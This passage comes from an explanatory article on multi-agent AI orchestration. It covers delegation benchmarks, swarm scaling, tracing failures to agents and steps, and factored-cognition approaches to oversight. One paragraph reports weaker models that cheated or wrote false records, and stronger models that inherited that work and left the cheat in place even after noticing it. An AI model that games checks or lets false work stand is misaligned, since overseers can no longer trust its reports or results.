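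Written advice also helped. The researchers had language models turn earlier runs into workflows, tips and profiles of the subagent models, then added these to the main agent's context. GPT-5.4's score on software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and its score on survey writing rose from 48.2 to 54.7. But advice from one task could lower scores on another. Haiku's wide-search score fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when its advice came from the document questions. Training on a narrow set of tasks could cause the same problem, and trained habits are harder to remove than written advice.

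### When models delegate, and to whom

An orchestrator also has to recognise when delegating isn't worth it. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MS-Eval* with 166 office-style tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation. They judged that 77 tasks suited a single agent and 89 called for subagents, and wrote a reference plan for when to delegate and to whom. Eight models attempted the tasks both alone and with the option to delegate.

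| Model | Delegated when not needed | Did not delegate when needed | Success rate relative to working alone | Cost relative to working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | 0.85 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 1.19 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | 0.75 | 1.7 |

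The last two columns convert the study's indices into ratios. Both ratios cover only tasks on which the model started subagents, and the cost ratio is further limited to the tasks it solved.

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost regardless of the task, and on the tasks it delegated, it succeeded less often and cost more than when it worked alone. Kimi K3 was the only model for which delegating improved success, speed and cost together. K3 delegated too little, missing half of the tasks that called for subagents, although Moonshot's training could have made its models delegate too readily. The test ran on Kimi Code, Moonshot's own scaffold, which may have favoured K3.

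Choosing the right subagents was also difficult. GLM-5.3's delegation matched the reference plans best, but it scored only 51.1% on a measure that combines the share of its assignments that were in the plan with the share of the plan it covered.

How often a model delegates depends heavily on the subagents available to it. With three general-purpose helpers, DeepSeek V4 Flash failed to delegate in 52.8% of the tasks that called for it and delegated in 9.0% of those that did not. With specialists such as a financial analyst and a report builder, it failed to delegate in only 16.8% of the tasks that called for it, but delegated in 57.1% of those that did not. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so frequent delegation in a product is weak evidence that its developer trained the model to delegate.

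Ding and colleagues then gave the same model their reference plans to follow. It succeeded about as often as when it worked alone and needed about 13% fewer critical steps, but it cost 3.2 times as much. If the plans are close to the best possible, better delegation on these tasks would mainly save time. However, the plans were designed to maximize parallel work, so cheaper ones may exist.

Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues examined 625 cases in which a model did better with the option to delegate than as a single agent, and 703 in which it did worse. In 305 of the 625 cases that went better, the main agent started no subagents. Ding and colleagues suggest that the instructions about delegation sometimes improved its solo work. But the main agent also worked alone in 254 of the 703 cases that went worse, so ordinary variation between runs may explain much of this. Subagents helped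 most often by keeping bulky material out of the main agent's context. In over half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause was a subagent's error that spread to the final result.

### Asking for what others know

Sometimes a subagent has the right information but doesn't realise that it matters, so the orchestrator has to ask for it. In the company list, for example, a subagent might read that a firm had a predecessor but report only the later founding year. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as members of small teams on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In the tasks on sharing information, a scripted teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't see its importance. The study scored each model only on tasks that the model could solve alone when given all the facts,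 so a failure reflects its teamwork more than its general ability.

The five frontier models passed 88% of the information-sharing tests, while the seven open-weight models passed only 30%. Kimi K3 passed 35%. Some closed models did no better, including Grok 4.7 at 24% and GPT-6 Luna at 20%. In most of these failures, the model showed no sign of noticing the problem. Telling a model to ask more questions may therefore help only if it also learns to recognise when something is missing.

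Frontier models had more trouble repairing bad work. They passed 81% of tests in which they took over from a weaker model that had cheated or written a false record, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those the final code still contained the cheat. In many cases the model had pointed out the problem but left it in place. An orchestrator that merges work from weaker subagents needs the same skill, although these tests did not have the models direct subagents.

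### Ten agents, a hundred agents

None of these tests varies only the number of agents. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 compares swarms of different sizes. According to Understanding AI, the largest gain came between one and ten agents, and gains beyond ten were much smaller. With two hours to work, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. A hundred agents use 200 agent-hours in two hours, so if ten agents caught up in less than twenty hours, they used fewer agent-hours. For the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic had reported that extra agents raised the BrowseComp score only from 83.7% to 86.6%.

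Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found much larger gains in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026). They compared the results of teams of identical agents with the best result from the same number of agents working independently. The teams had no orchestrator or assigned roles, and communicated through a shared directory. The researchers prompted each agent to claim a different approach, publish its evidence, and adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

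| Test | Agents | Best independent result | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, share of games solved | 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, share of games solved | 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Compressing an image classifier, size in bytes (smaller is better) | 4 | 3,160 | 1,957 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. It took 13 independent agents to match the team of three, and 33 to match the team of five. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the groups of 13 and 33 used 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams they matched. Communication held the teams back at first, and the independent agents were ahead below about 400,000 output tokens per agent.

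Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked for 96 hours on a classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. Their program was 1,957 bytes, also smaller than the best human solution, which was 2,461 bytes. In a third test, packing irregular shapes into a rectangle, teams of four Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.922, while the strongest solo run reached 0.893.

All 64 agents that tried one game, LP85, alone failed to solve it, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. Running five agents independently is unlikely to close that gap. Zero successes in 64 attempts is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6% per attempt, and even at that rate, five independent agents would solve the game only about 21% of the time. Teams probably do better because one agent's discovery can save the others from using their limited moves to find it again.

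The gains were concentrated in a few games, though. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games at least once, and made less progress than independent agents on seven. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on ARC-AGI-3, so for this test, waiting for a better model would have helped more than adding agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the available feedback may not show which partial solution is better, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

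These results conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. Park and colleagues used teams of three to five agents, within the range where Anthropic also saw its largest gain.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared ways of organizing 100 agents. They ran Qwen3.8-27B on twelve long, automatically scored tasks and gave every agent twelve hours. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on ten of the twelve tasks. The researchers also ran a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. On those four tasks, a single team's score fell as it grew from 64 to 100 agents.

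The explanation is mostly statistical. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. In a task on classifying the nodes of a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. A single team of 100 gets only one draw, so it gains nothing from luck.

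Developers can apply best-of-N to the teams themselves, as well as use it as a baseline for judging them. Applying it to teams requires a reliable way to pick the best result, which the company list lacks.

The same study found that teams of ten in which a manager agent assigned the work scored lower than teams whose members simply shared notes on a forum. A manager trained for the job might do better, but the result suggests that adding an orchestrator does not by itself improve a team.

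Fixed roles do not guarantee a gain either. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team that had separate planning and executing roles. With equal numbers of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. When the team could use two to three times as much computing, both scored 0.739.

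### Toby Ord's estimate

Economists have a simple formula for the diminishing returns of adding people to a task. If one worker produces one unit of output in a given time, $N$ workers produce

$$Y = N^{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a hundred workers produce a hundred times as much as one. A lower value means they duplicate work or get in each other's way, so economists call $\lambda$ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol.

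| Agents, and cost relative to one agent | Output if λ = 0.5 | Output if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 631 |

A hundred agents would therefore cost 100 times as much as one agent but produce only about 10 to 25 times as much, so each unit of output would cost about 4 to 10 times as much.

The estimate is for swarms of copies of one model. In Understanding AI's account, its main support is Ord's remark that it closely matches economists' figures for human teams. This is weak evidence, because copies of a model may get in each other's way for different reasons than people do. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) reports a coordination experiment with a smaller speedup than Ord's range would predict. Agents planned routes for robots while a coordinator checked each proposed change against the overall goal. Six agents finished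 about twice as fast as one, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 times as fast in Ord's range.

If $\lambda$ is constant, going from 10 to 100 agents also multiplies output by as much as going from 1 to 10. The results for Opus 5.5 and for Wang and colleagues' large teams do not fit this well. Test scores are an imperfect measure of output, since they can approach a ceiling, but $\lambda$ probably falls as a swarm grows. The figure for 10,000 agents is therefore likely too high.

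### When training an orchestrator is worthwhile

Ord's formula shows why a developer might still want to train orchestration. If training raised $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.7, ten agents would produce about 1.6 times as much as before, and a hundred agents 2.5 times as much, for the same running cost. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies that run large swarms and want to finish quickly, as in AI research, where faster experiments can lead to a better next model. Noam Brown of OpenAI does not expect swarms to speed up such research a hundredfold soon, but does not rule out a threefold speedup.

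There is less evidence that training can raise $\lambda$ by that much. Moonshot's own figures for K2.5 show a clearer gain in speed than in accuracy, and s³ gave its teams a lead in the maze that was gone by eight agents. Park and colleagues obtained large gains with a written protocol, and written advice improved SwarmBench's orchestrators. To justify the cost of training, a developer should compare the trained orchestrator with a well-prompted one at an equal budget, using both familiar subagents and new ones.

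A good single agent is still the better choice for many tasks, because it avoids the overhead of coordination when the work is short, when each step depends on the one before, or when nobody can check partial results along the way. Paying for a stronger model can also be better value than adding agents. Wang and colleagues compared five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, working independently, with as many Qwen3.8-27B teams as the same money would buy. The teams won on only four of eight tasks. In Cursor's SQLite experiment, the cost varied almost eightfold depending on the models used, though every new run eventually passed all the tests.

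A fixed workflow is better when people know in advance how to divide the work. For the 60 companies, a simple loop over the list needs no planning, cannot leave a company out, and always splits the list the same way. Developers can also fix only the outer structure and let the agents organise themselves within it. In Wang and colleagues' most successful arrangement, people set the number and size of the teams, the ten agents in each team decided among themselves who did what, and a program picked the best result.

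## Tracing a failure to the agent and step that caused it

A test score shows how often a team of agents fails. To fix the team, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made identifying the agent and step a task that researchers can score. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled some of the systems, and people designed the rest. Human experts read the logs and labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error.

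The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z$ be 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the failed run $\tau$ continued from a corrected step $t$. The decisive step is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 0 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, give an example from the benchmark, in which a team had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left out *Demon Slayer*, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Step 16 is the decisive error, because the table was correct and the last step only passed on the wrong count.

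The labels depend on the experts' judgement of what a correction would have changed. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that annotators have neither a perfect replacement for the faulty step nor a way to regenerate the rest of the run. The logs also contain only what each agent wrote, not what it had read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs in at least 21% of the 184 cases.

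A language model can look for the error in three ways, all tested on the benchmark. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this with that half, so a log of 100 steps takes about seven decisions. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step.

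### Better methods and easier tests

Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with models from 2026 and added their own, DeFA. These are the results with GLM-5.2, the model with which DeFA did best:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
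| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A newer model alone made little difference to the all-at-once method, which still finds the exact step in fewer than one run in five. DeFA first maps which steps used the content of earlier ones, such as when an agent uses a retrieved number in a calculation. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where their content came from and what later agents did with it, and has a model compare these steps. This makes DeFA far more precise, but the all-at-once method gets within three steps of the error almost as often as DeFA does. That may be close enough for a person reading the log, but an automatic repair needs the exact step.

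Zhang et al. (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to trace failures. In *AgenTracer*, they report that it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

*Who&When Pro*, a successor benchmark from 2026, uses failures with known causes instead of relying on experts' guesses. It replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen step and injects an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps a run only if the error makes it fail, which leaves 12,326 failed runs. On 300 of the text runs, DeFA identified the right step 80.3% of the time. On the 89 of these that count towards the agent score, it identified the right agent 85.4% of the time.

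These scores are much higher than those on Who&When, mostly because the tests differ rather than because the methods improved. With the same model, the all-at-once method finds the right step in 69.7% of the Pro runs, compared with 17.9% on Who&When.

Injected errors may be easier to recognise. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two text systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. A simple word-counting classifier, which scored each step without seeing any other, picked the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs. In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the injected error, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on this system's labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the pair added plausible reasoning after the error.

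Models without this fine-tuning lost at most 9 points, so the lead of DeFA, which uses ordinary models, does not necessarily come from such cues. But the audit suggests that a high score on injected errors may not carry over to natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that saw one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. DeFA's 52.7% on Who&When is therefore a better guide than scores on injected errors to how often current methods find the exact step in natural failures, though some of the labels there are doubtful.

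More complete logs also make failures easier to trace. For the TraceElephant benchmark, Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems and recorded each agent's inputs and configuration as well as its output. With the complete record, a judging agent that could look up parts of the trace correctly identified the responsible agent in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the judge rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy on the step by only about 3 percentage points. These figures can't be compared directly with DeFA's, because the failures and the models were different.

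### What the outcomes of many runs leave open

Developers can also look for causes by comparing the outcomes of many runs, the same method used in training to select which behaviour to reinforce. Two things Zhang observed about training also limit this approach.

One is what Zhang calls credit diffusion, the weakening of a shared score as evidence about any one agent. A simple model shows how quickly this might happen as a team grows. Suppose the score of a run is the sum of $n$ independent contributions, one from each agent, that all vary by the same amount. The correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's score is then

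$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a team of $n$ members, which is 0.5 for a team of four and 0.1 for a team of a hundred. Telling a correlation apart from zero takes roughly $4/\rho^2$ runs, or $4n$ here. A developer would therefore need about 16 runs to learn whether one member of the small team mattered, and about 400 for one member of the large team.

This calculation applies to individual agents. A behavior that all hundred agents share can affect the score a hundred times over, so it is easier to detect. That may be why training a shared policy can improve a team even when nobody can tell which agent helped.

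Zhang's other observation concerns the decision to start a subagent. Let $G_t$ be the trace up to the moment of the decision and $R$ the final score. The value of spawning is

$$E[R \mid G_t, \text{spawn}] - E[R \mid G_t, \text{no spawn}]$$

Logs usually provide a different comparison, between runs with a subagent and runs without one. Suppose an orchestrator starts a checking subagent for every difficult list of companies and for none of the easy ones. It succeeds on 50% of the difficult lists and 80% of the easy ones, which makes the checker look harmful. But the checker helped if the success rate on difficult lists would have been only 30% without it, and did harm if the rate would have been 60%. The logs would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the checker helped, however many runs they contain.

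Random variation would help, because the orchestrator would sometimes make the opposite choice in a similar situation. But training tends to remove this variation as the policy settles on one choice. Developers then have to restore the run to the moment of the decision and force the other choice several times, much as the researchers did with the bidding agents in Minecraft. A decision not to spawn is also easy to overlook, because it leaves no subagent or messages in the trace.

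A judge with hindsight may also blame an orchestrator that delegated sensibly given what it knew, but failed because of something a subagent discovered later. The prompt for the judging model in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) therefore limits blame to cases where the orchestrator could reasonably have chosen better at the time. It adds that a failed task, a timeout or a tool error does not by itself show that the orchestration was at fault.

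### When two faults cause one failure

The definition of a decisive error works best when a run contains one fault. Suppose one of the 60 companies was registered in 1987 but grew out of a workshop that opened in 1962. The orchestrator asks a subagent "when the company began", and the subagent returns 1962. Another subagent has collected the official registration dates. When the orchestrator merges the replies, it copies 1962 into the table without checking it against the registration date.

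| Instruction | Merge | Year in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Checked | 1987, correct |
| Clear | Unchecked | 1987, correct |
| Vague | Checked | 1987, correct |
| Vague | Unchecked | 1962, wrong |

The run fails only because the instruction was vague and the merge was unchecked, so fixing either one would prevent the failure. Under the rule in Who&When, the decisive error is the instruction, because it came first. Under the rule in TraceElephant, if a later agent was responsible for catching a mistake, the decisive error is the point where it failed to do so. That point is the merge if checking was part of the orchestrator's job. A tool that followed one rule perfectly would then be wrong about this run under the other.

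Both rules lead to the orchestrator, because it wrote the instruction and did the merging. When one agent makes most of the important decisions in a system, a tool can score well at naming the agent without helping a developer much.

A Shapley division, which comes from game theory, shares the blame instead. It adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the chance of failure when it is added:

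$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \bigl[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of faults, $B$ is the set of faults already present when fault $i$ is added, and $v$ is the probability of failure with a given set of faults. Adding either the vague instruction or the unchecked merge first leaves the probability at 0, and adding the other then raises it to 1. Each fault comes second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the blame.

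The same method works when agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the table is wrong in 5% of runs with neither fault, 20% with only the vague instruction, 10% with only the unchecked merge, and 80% with both. The shares are then:

- for the instruction, half of (0.20 − 0.05) + (0.80 − 0.10), or 0.425;
- for the merge, half of (0.10 − 0.05) + (0.80 − 0.20), or 0.325.

The two shares add up to 0.75, the whole increase in the failure rate. The instruction gets the larger share because it raises the failure rate more on its own than the other fault does.

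A fair division of blame may not show how many faults a developer has to repair. In the original example, repairing one fault is enough. If either fault alone would have spoiled the table, the developer has to repair both, but the Shapley division still gives each fault half, because whichever comes first does all the damage. The rule in Who&When finds no decisive error in this second case, because no single correction rescues the run.

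The table of four combinations distinguishes the two cases, so it is more useful to the developer than any division of blame. But such tables can require many runs, because each combination needs several, and three suspected faults have 8 combinations while ten have 1,024. Even a complete table doesn't determine which repair to make. Clarifying the instruction adds one sentence. Checking every merge uses tokens in every run, but it would also catch mistakes unrelated to the instruction.

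Assigning credit is also harder when the orchestrator chooses its own team. Zhang notes that the usual assumptions behind Shapley credit no longer hold when the set of agents results from a decision. With a clearer instruction, the orchestrator might start only one subagent for this company. The repaired run would then have no second date to compare and no faulty merge, so the table could not be filled in.

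Failures with several causes are probably common. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* describes them as frequent in complex tasks. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the views of several annotators and allows more than one faulty step per run. This complicates scoring, but it fits the company example better than a rule that assigns each failure a single cause.

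### Does learned orchestration make it harder?

None of these benchmarks directly compares trained orchestration with hand-written orchestration. TraceElephant comes closest, with one system that assembles its team during the run and another with fixed roles, but Chen and colleagues don't describe either as having a trained orchestrator.

| System | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
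| Captain-Agent, team assembled during the run | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One, fixed roles | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent, a single agent with tools | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

This is some evidence against the worry that changing roles make failures harder to trace. There were so few failures, though, that the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about 14 points between the first two systems. If judges do no better on the single-agent system, where there is no team, much of the difficulty must come from following a long chain of reasoning and tool calls, no matter who divided the work.

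Changing roles make it harder to track failures across runs. In a fixed workflow, a developer can count how often the reviewer fails and rewrite the reviewer's prompt. If the orchestrator invents a "registry specialist" in one run and a "corporate historian" in the next, there may be no role to keep statistics on. A developer could group the subagents by task instead, but someone has to decide which tasks are alike. According to *SemaClaw* (2026), when an orchestrator makes its decisions during the run, developers have to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards to learn whether the split, the worker or the handover between them failed. This difficulty applies to prompted orchestrators as much as to trained ones.

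Short replies from subagents also make errors harder to trace, but mainly for the orchestrator. If the scaffold saved everything, a developer can read both the page that a subagent misread and the orchestrator's plain-language instructions. TraceElephant's results show how useful this record is. Access to it depends on what the scaffold saves and who may read the logs, not on how the orchestrator was trained. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, misunderstood who was leading the agents until they had most of the transcripts.

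The best argument that learned orchestration remains traceable is that developers can rerun it with one change, such as a clearer instruction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, think researchers should have to do this before claiming that something in a run caused its failure. They had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, and by the more generous of two counts, only three papers restored a run partway through and continued the same agent from there.

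A replayed run can also differ from the original if it starts from an incomplete snapshot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points, in a setting where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot several times with the same random seed and let a fixed program continue. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of tool calls failed, and at 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

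A developer who checked only whether the copies agreed would have trusted the replay. The final grade was also the same in every case, so comparing outcomes would not have revealed the problem. The experiment used no language model, and it is unknown how much such differences change what real agents do. Exact replay may not be possible with models that run on another company's servers. If it isn't, developers have to run both versions many times and compare how often each fails.

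A replay has to restore external state, such as files, as well as the messages. If a subagent has already written the wrong year, 1962, to a shared file, correcting only its reply leaves the orchestrator with the right year in the reply and the wrong one in the file. The original run never contained that conflict, so the replay may be poor evidence of what happened in it.

All this also applies to fixed workflows, which are not easy to diagnose either. Many of the runs behind the MAST failure categories came from systems with written roles, and the annotators at first barely agreed on what had gone wrong in the runs.

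When subagents share weights, an error can come from the policy they all run on, and a method that must name one agent and one step cannot report that cause. Suppose six subagents run on the same policy and all mistake predecessors for the companies themselves. A tracer may correctly attribute one wrong row to the third subagent, but correcting that step fixes only that row. The same problem would occur in a fixed workflow that used one model for every role. Training the orchestrator and its subagents together adds to the problem because they can learn habits that depend on each other.

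Training an orchestrator mainly affects how much a developer can find out after locating the faulty step. If a programmer's loop sends a vague template to every subagent, the developer can read the template, ask the programmer about it, and correct it. When a trained orchestrator writes a vague instruction, the developer can read it in the trace but can't see why training made it likely. Short instructions may have been good enough for most of the training tasks, or they may have happened to appear in runs that succeeded for other reasons. Credit diffusion makes the second explanation plausible. Adding a correction to the prompt may stop the behaviour without revealing which explanation was right.

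Prompted orchestrators share some of this opacity, because their models also learned habits in training. The difference in degree still matters, because many failures seem to begin with the orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), annotators traced more failures to the orchestrator than to the agents carrying out the work in all four systems, and up to 79.0% in one of them. The orchestrator's role partly explains this, according to the study, because it has to handle the other agents' errors and can then be blamed for them.

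Learned orchestration therefore probably doesn't make the faulty step much harder to identify when the logs are complete, but it makes the reason for that step harder to find. A direct test would compare three orchestrators using the same scaffold, subagents and tasks: a hand-written workflow, a prompted model, and the same model after training in delegation. Researchers would collect natural failures from each, since injected errors can be recognizable as artificial, and measure how often judges find the faulty step. They would also measure how often a repair based on the diagnosis prevents the same failure on new tasks. The trained orchestrator would be most likely to do worse on this second measure.

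## Factored cognition: the hope that small steps can be checked

Years before developers trained orchestrators for speed and accuracy, some AI safety researchers wanted to split tasks in the hope that people could judge AI systems' work piece by piece. They expected these systems to take on work that nobody could judge as a whole.

### A person who consults copies of himself

In January 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version of this called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without limit. The models that call themselves on parts of a long input have a similar structure.

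HCH is a definition rather than a design, since nobody can build a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly. Christiano meant it to specify what a person would conclude after thinking a question through with unlimited help. He did not know whether buildable versions would be as capable as the AI inside them. He also thought that a more guarded Hugh would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect Hugh's interests.

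Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. People's quick judgments may be poor, and finding out how well each design works could take ten years. So a person, H, asks the current model, X, several easier questions, such as which design costs more and what could go wrong with each. H then combines the answers, deciding for example how much risk is acceptable. Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly:

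$$X_{\text{new}} \approx \text{Amplify}^H(X)$$

Here $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the answer that H reaches with the help of several copies of X. The improved model can answer harder subquestions, which makes H's next answers better, and the process repeats. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks. In one, a rule $\sigma$ sends each of 64 items to another item, and the question is where item $x$ ends up after the rule has been applied $k$ times. The split uses two identities:

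$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

To find where an item is after 13 applications, H asks X where it is after six, then where six more would take it from there, and looks up the last application. X first learns to answer for two and three applications, which H can work out by looking up single applications. X can then learn to answer for four to seven, then eight to fifteen, and eventually up to 63.

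The method learned all five tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But H was a short program, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't test whether people can split interesting real tasks.

The finished model also answers alone. The splits serve only to produce training data, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way. Even if a person approved every split during training, those splits would not show how the finished model reasons. Trained orchestrators are easier to inspect in this respect because they divide the work in writing each time they run.

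### What was supposed to make it safe

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can solve hard problems by splitting them into small, mostly independent parts, an idea it called factored cognition. In its early designs, each worker had about 15 minutes and saw only one question and the answers to any subquestions they asked. Anything that influenced the final answer therefore had to be written down.

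The safety argument rests on three conditions:

- each question is small and self-contained, so that someone can check its answer without knowing the whole task;
- each worker has little context, so that no hidden plan or bias can build up over many steps;
- the overseer endorses the split, and can check that correct answers to the parts would justify the answer to the whole.

If all three hold, a bad result can only come from a series of steps that people would have approved individually. Ought considered this a better starting point than judging results alone, but far from a guarantee.

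### Ought's experiments with people

Ought's project list, *Factored Cognition*, includes a 2018 experiment in relay programming. In ten-minute turns, 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles, each passing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. On one puzzle, a single faulty line was still in the code after 41 people had worked on it, because ten minutes was too short to find the fault in a large program. The experiment had no proper comparison with people working alone, and the volunteers had little practice, so it mainly shows how this kind of relay can fail.

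Ought (2020) later tested whether people could check an argument that someone else had already split into steps. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

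Without evidence, judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With subclaims and quotations, the method, which was meant to avoid accepting falsehoods, accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. The researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the judgments, which weakens this promising result. Another plausible setting gave an accuracy of 59%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

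One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", which seems to fit. But the reviewer meant that they were immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one was a college graduate. The second expert struggled to show this in a short quotation because the evidence was scattered through the review. A judge who read the whole review would probably have easily seen that the claim was false.

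Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and went on to build Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters.

### Summarising a novel in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a similar approach with the language model GPT-3, which could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. An ordinary program cut each novel into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the model learned from both.

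People could give this feedback without reading the novel, which made it over 50 times cheaper per example. Each summary also received its own reward, and no reward passed to other parts of the tree, so training avoided the problem of dividing one final score among many agents.

The best model wrote believable summaries of whole books, and people gave just over 5% of them six points out of seven. But on average, its summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries also scored well below the individual summaries they were built from, because errors accumulated with each round of summarizing.

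In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. Someone who doubts this can trace it back through the tree to the original passage. But the people who trained the model judged each summary only against the text the model was given. A checker who saw only the same passage might make the same mistake, and a summary one level up that repeated it would still be faithful to its input.

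Today's models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need this split to fit the book in. Splitting could still help people check the result.

### Separate contexts and faithful reasoning

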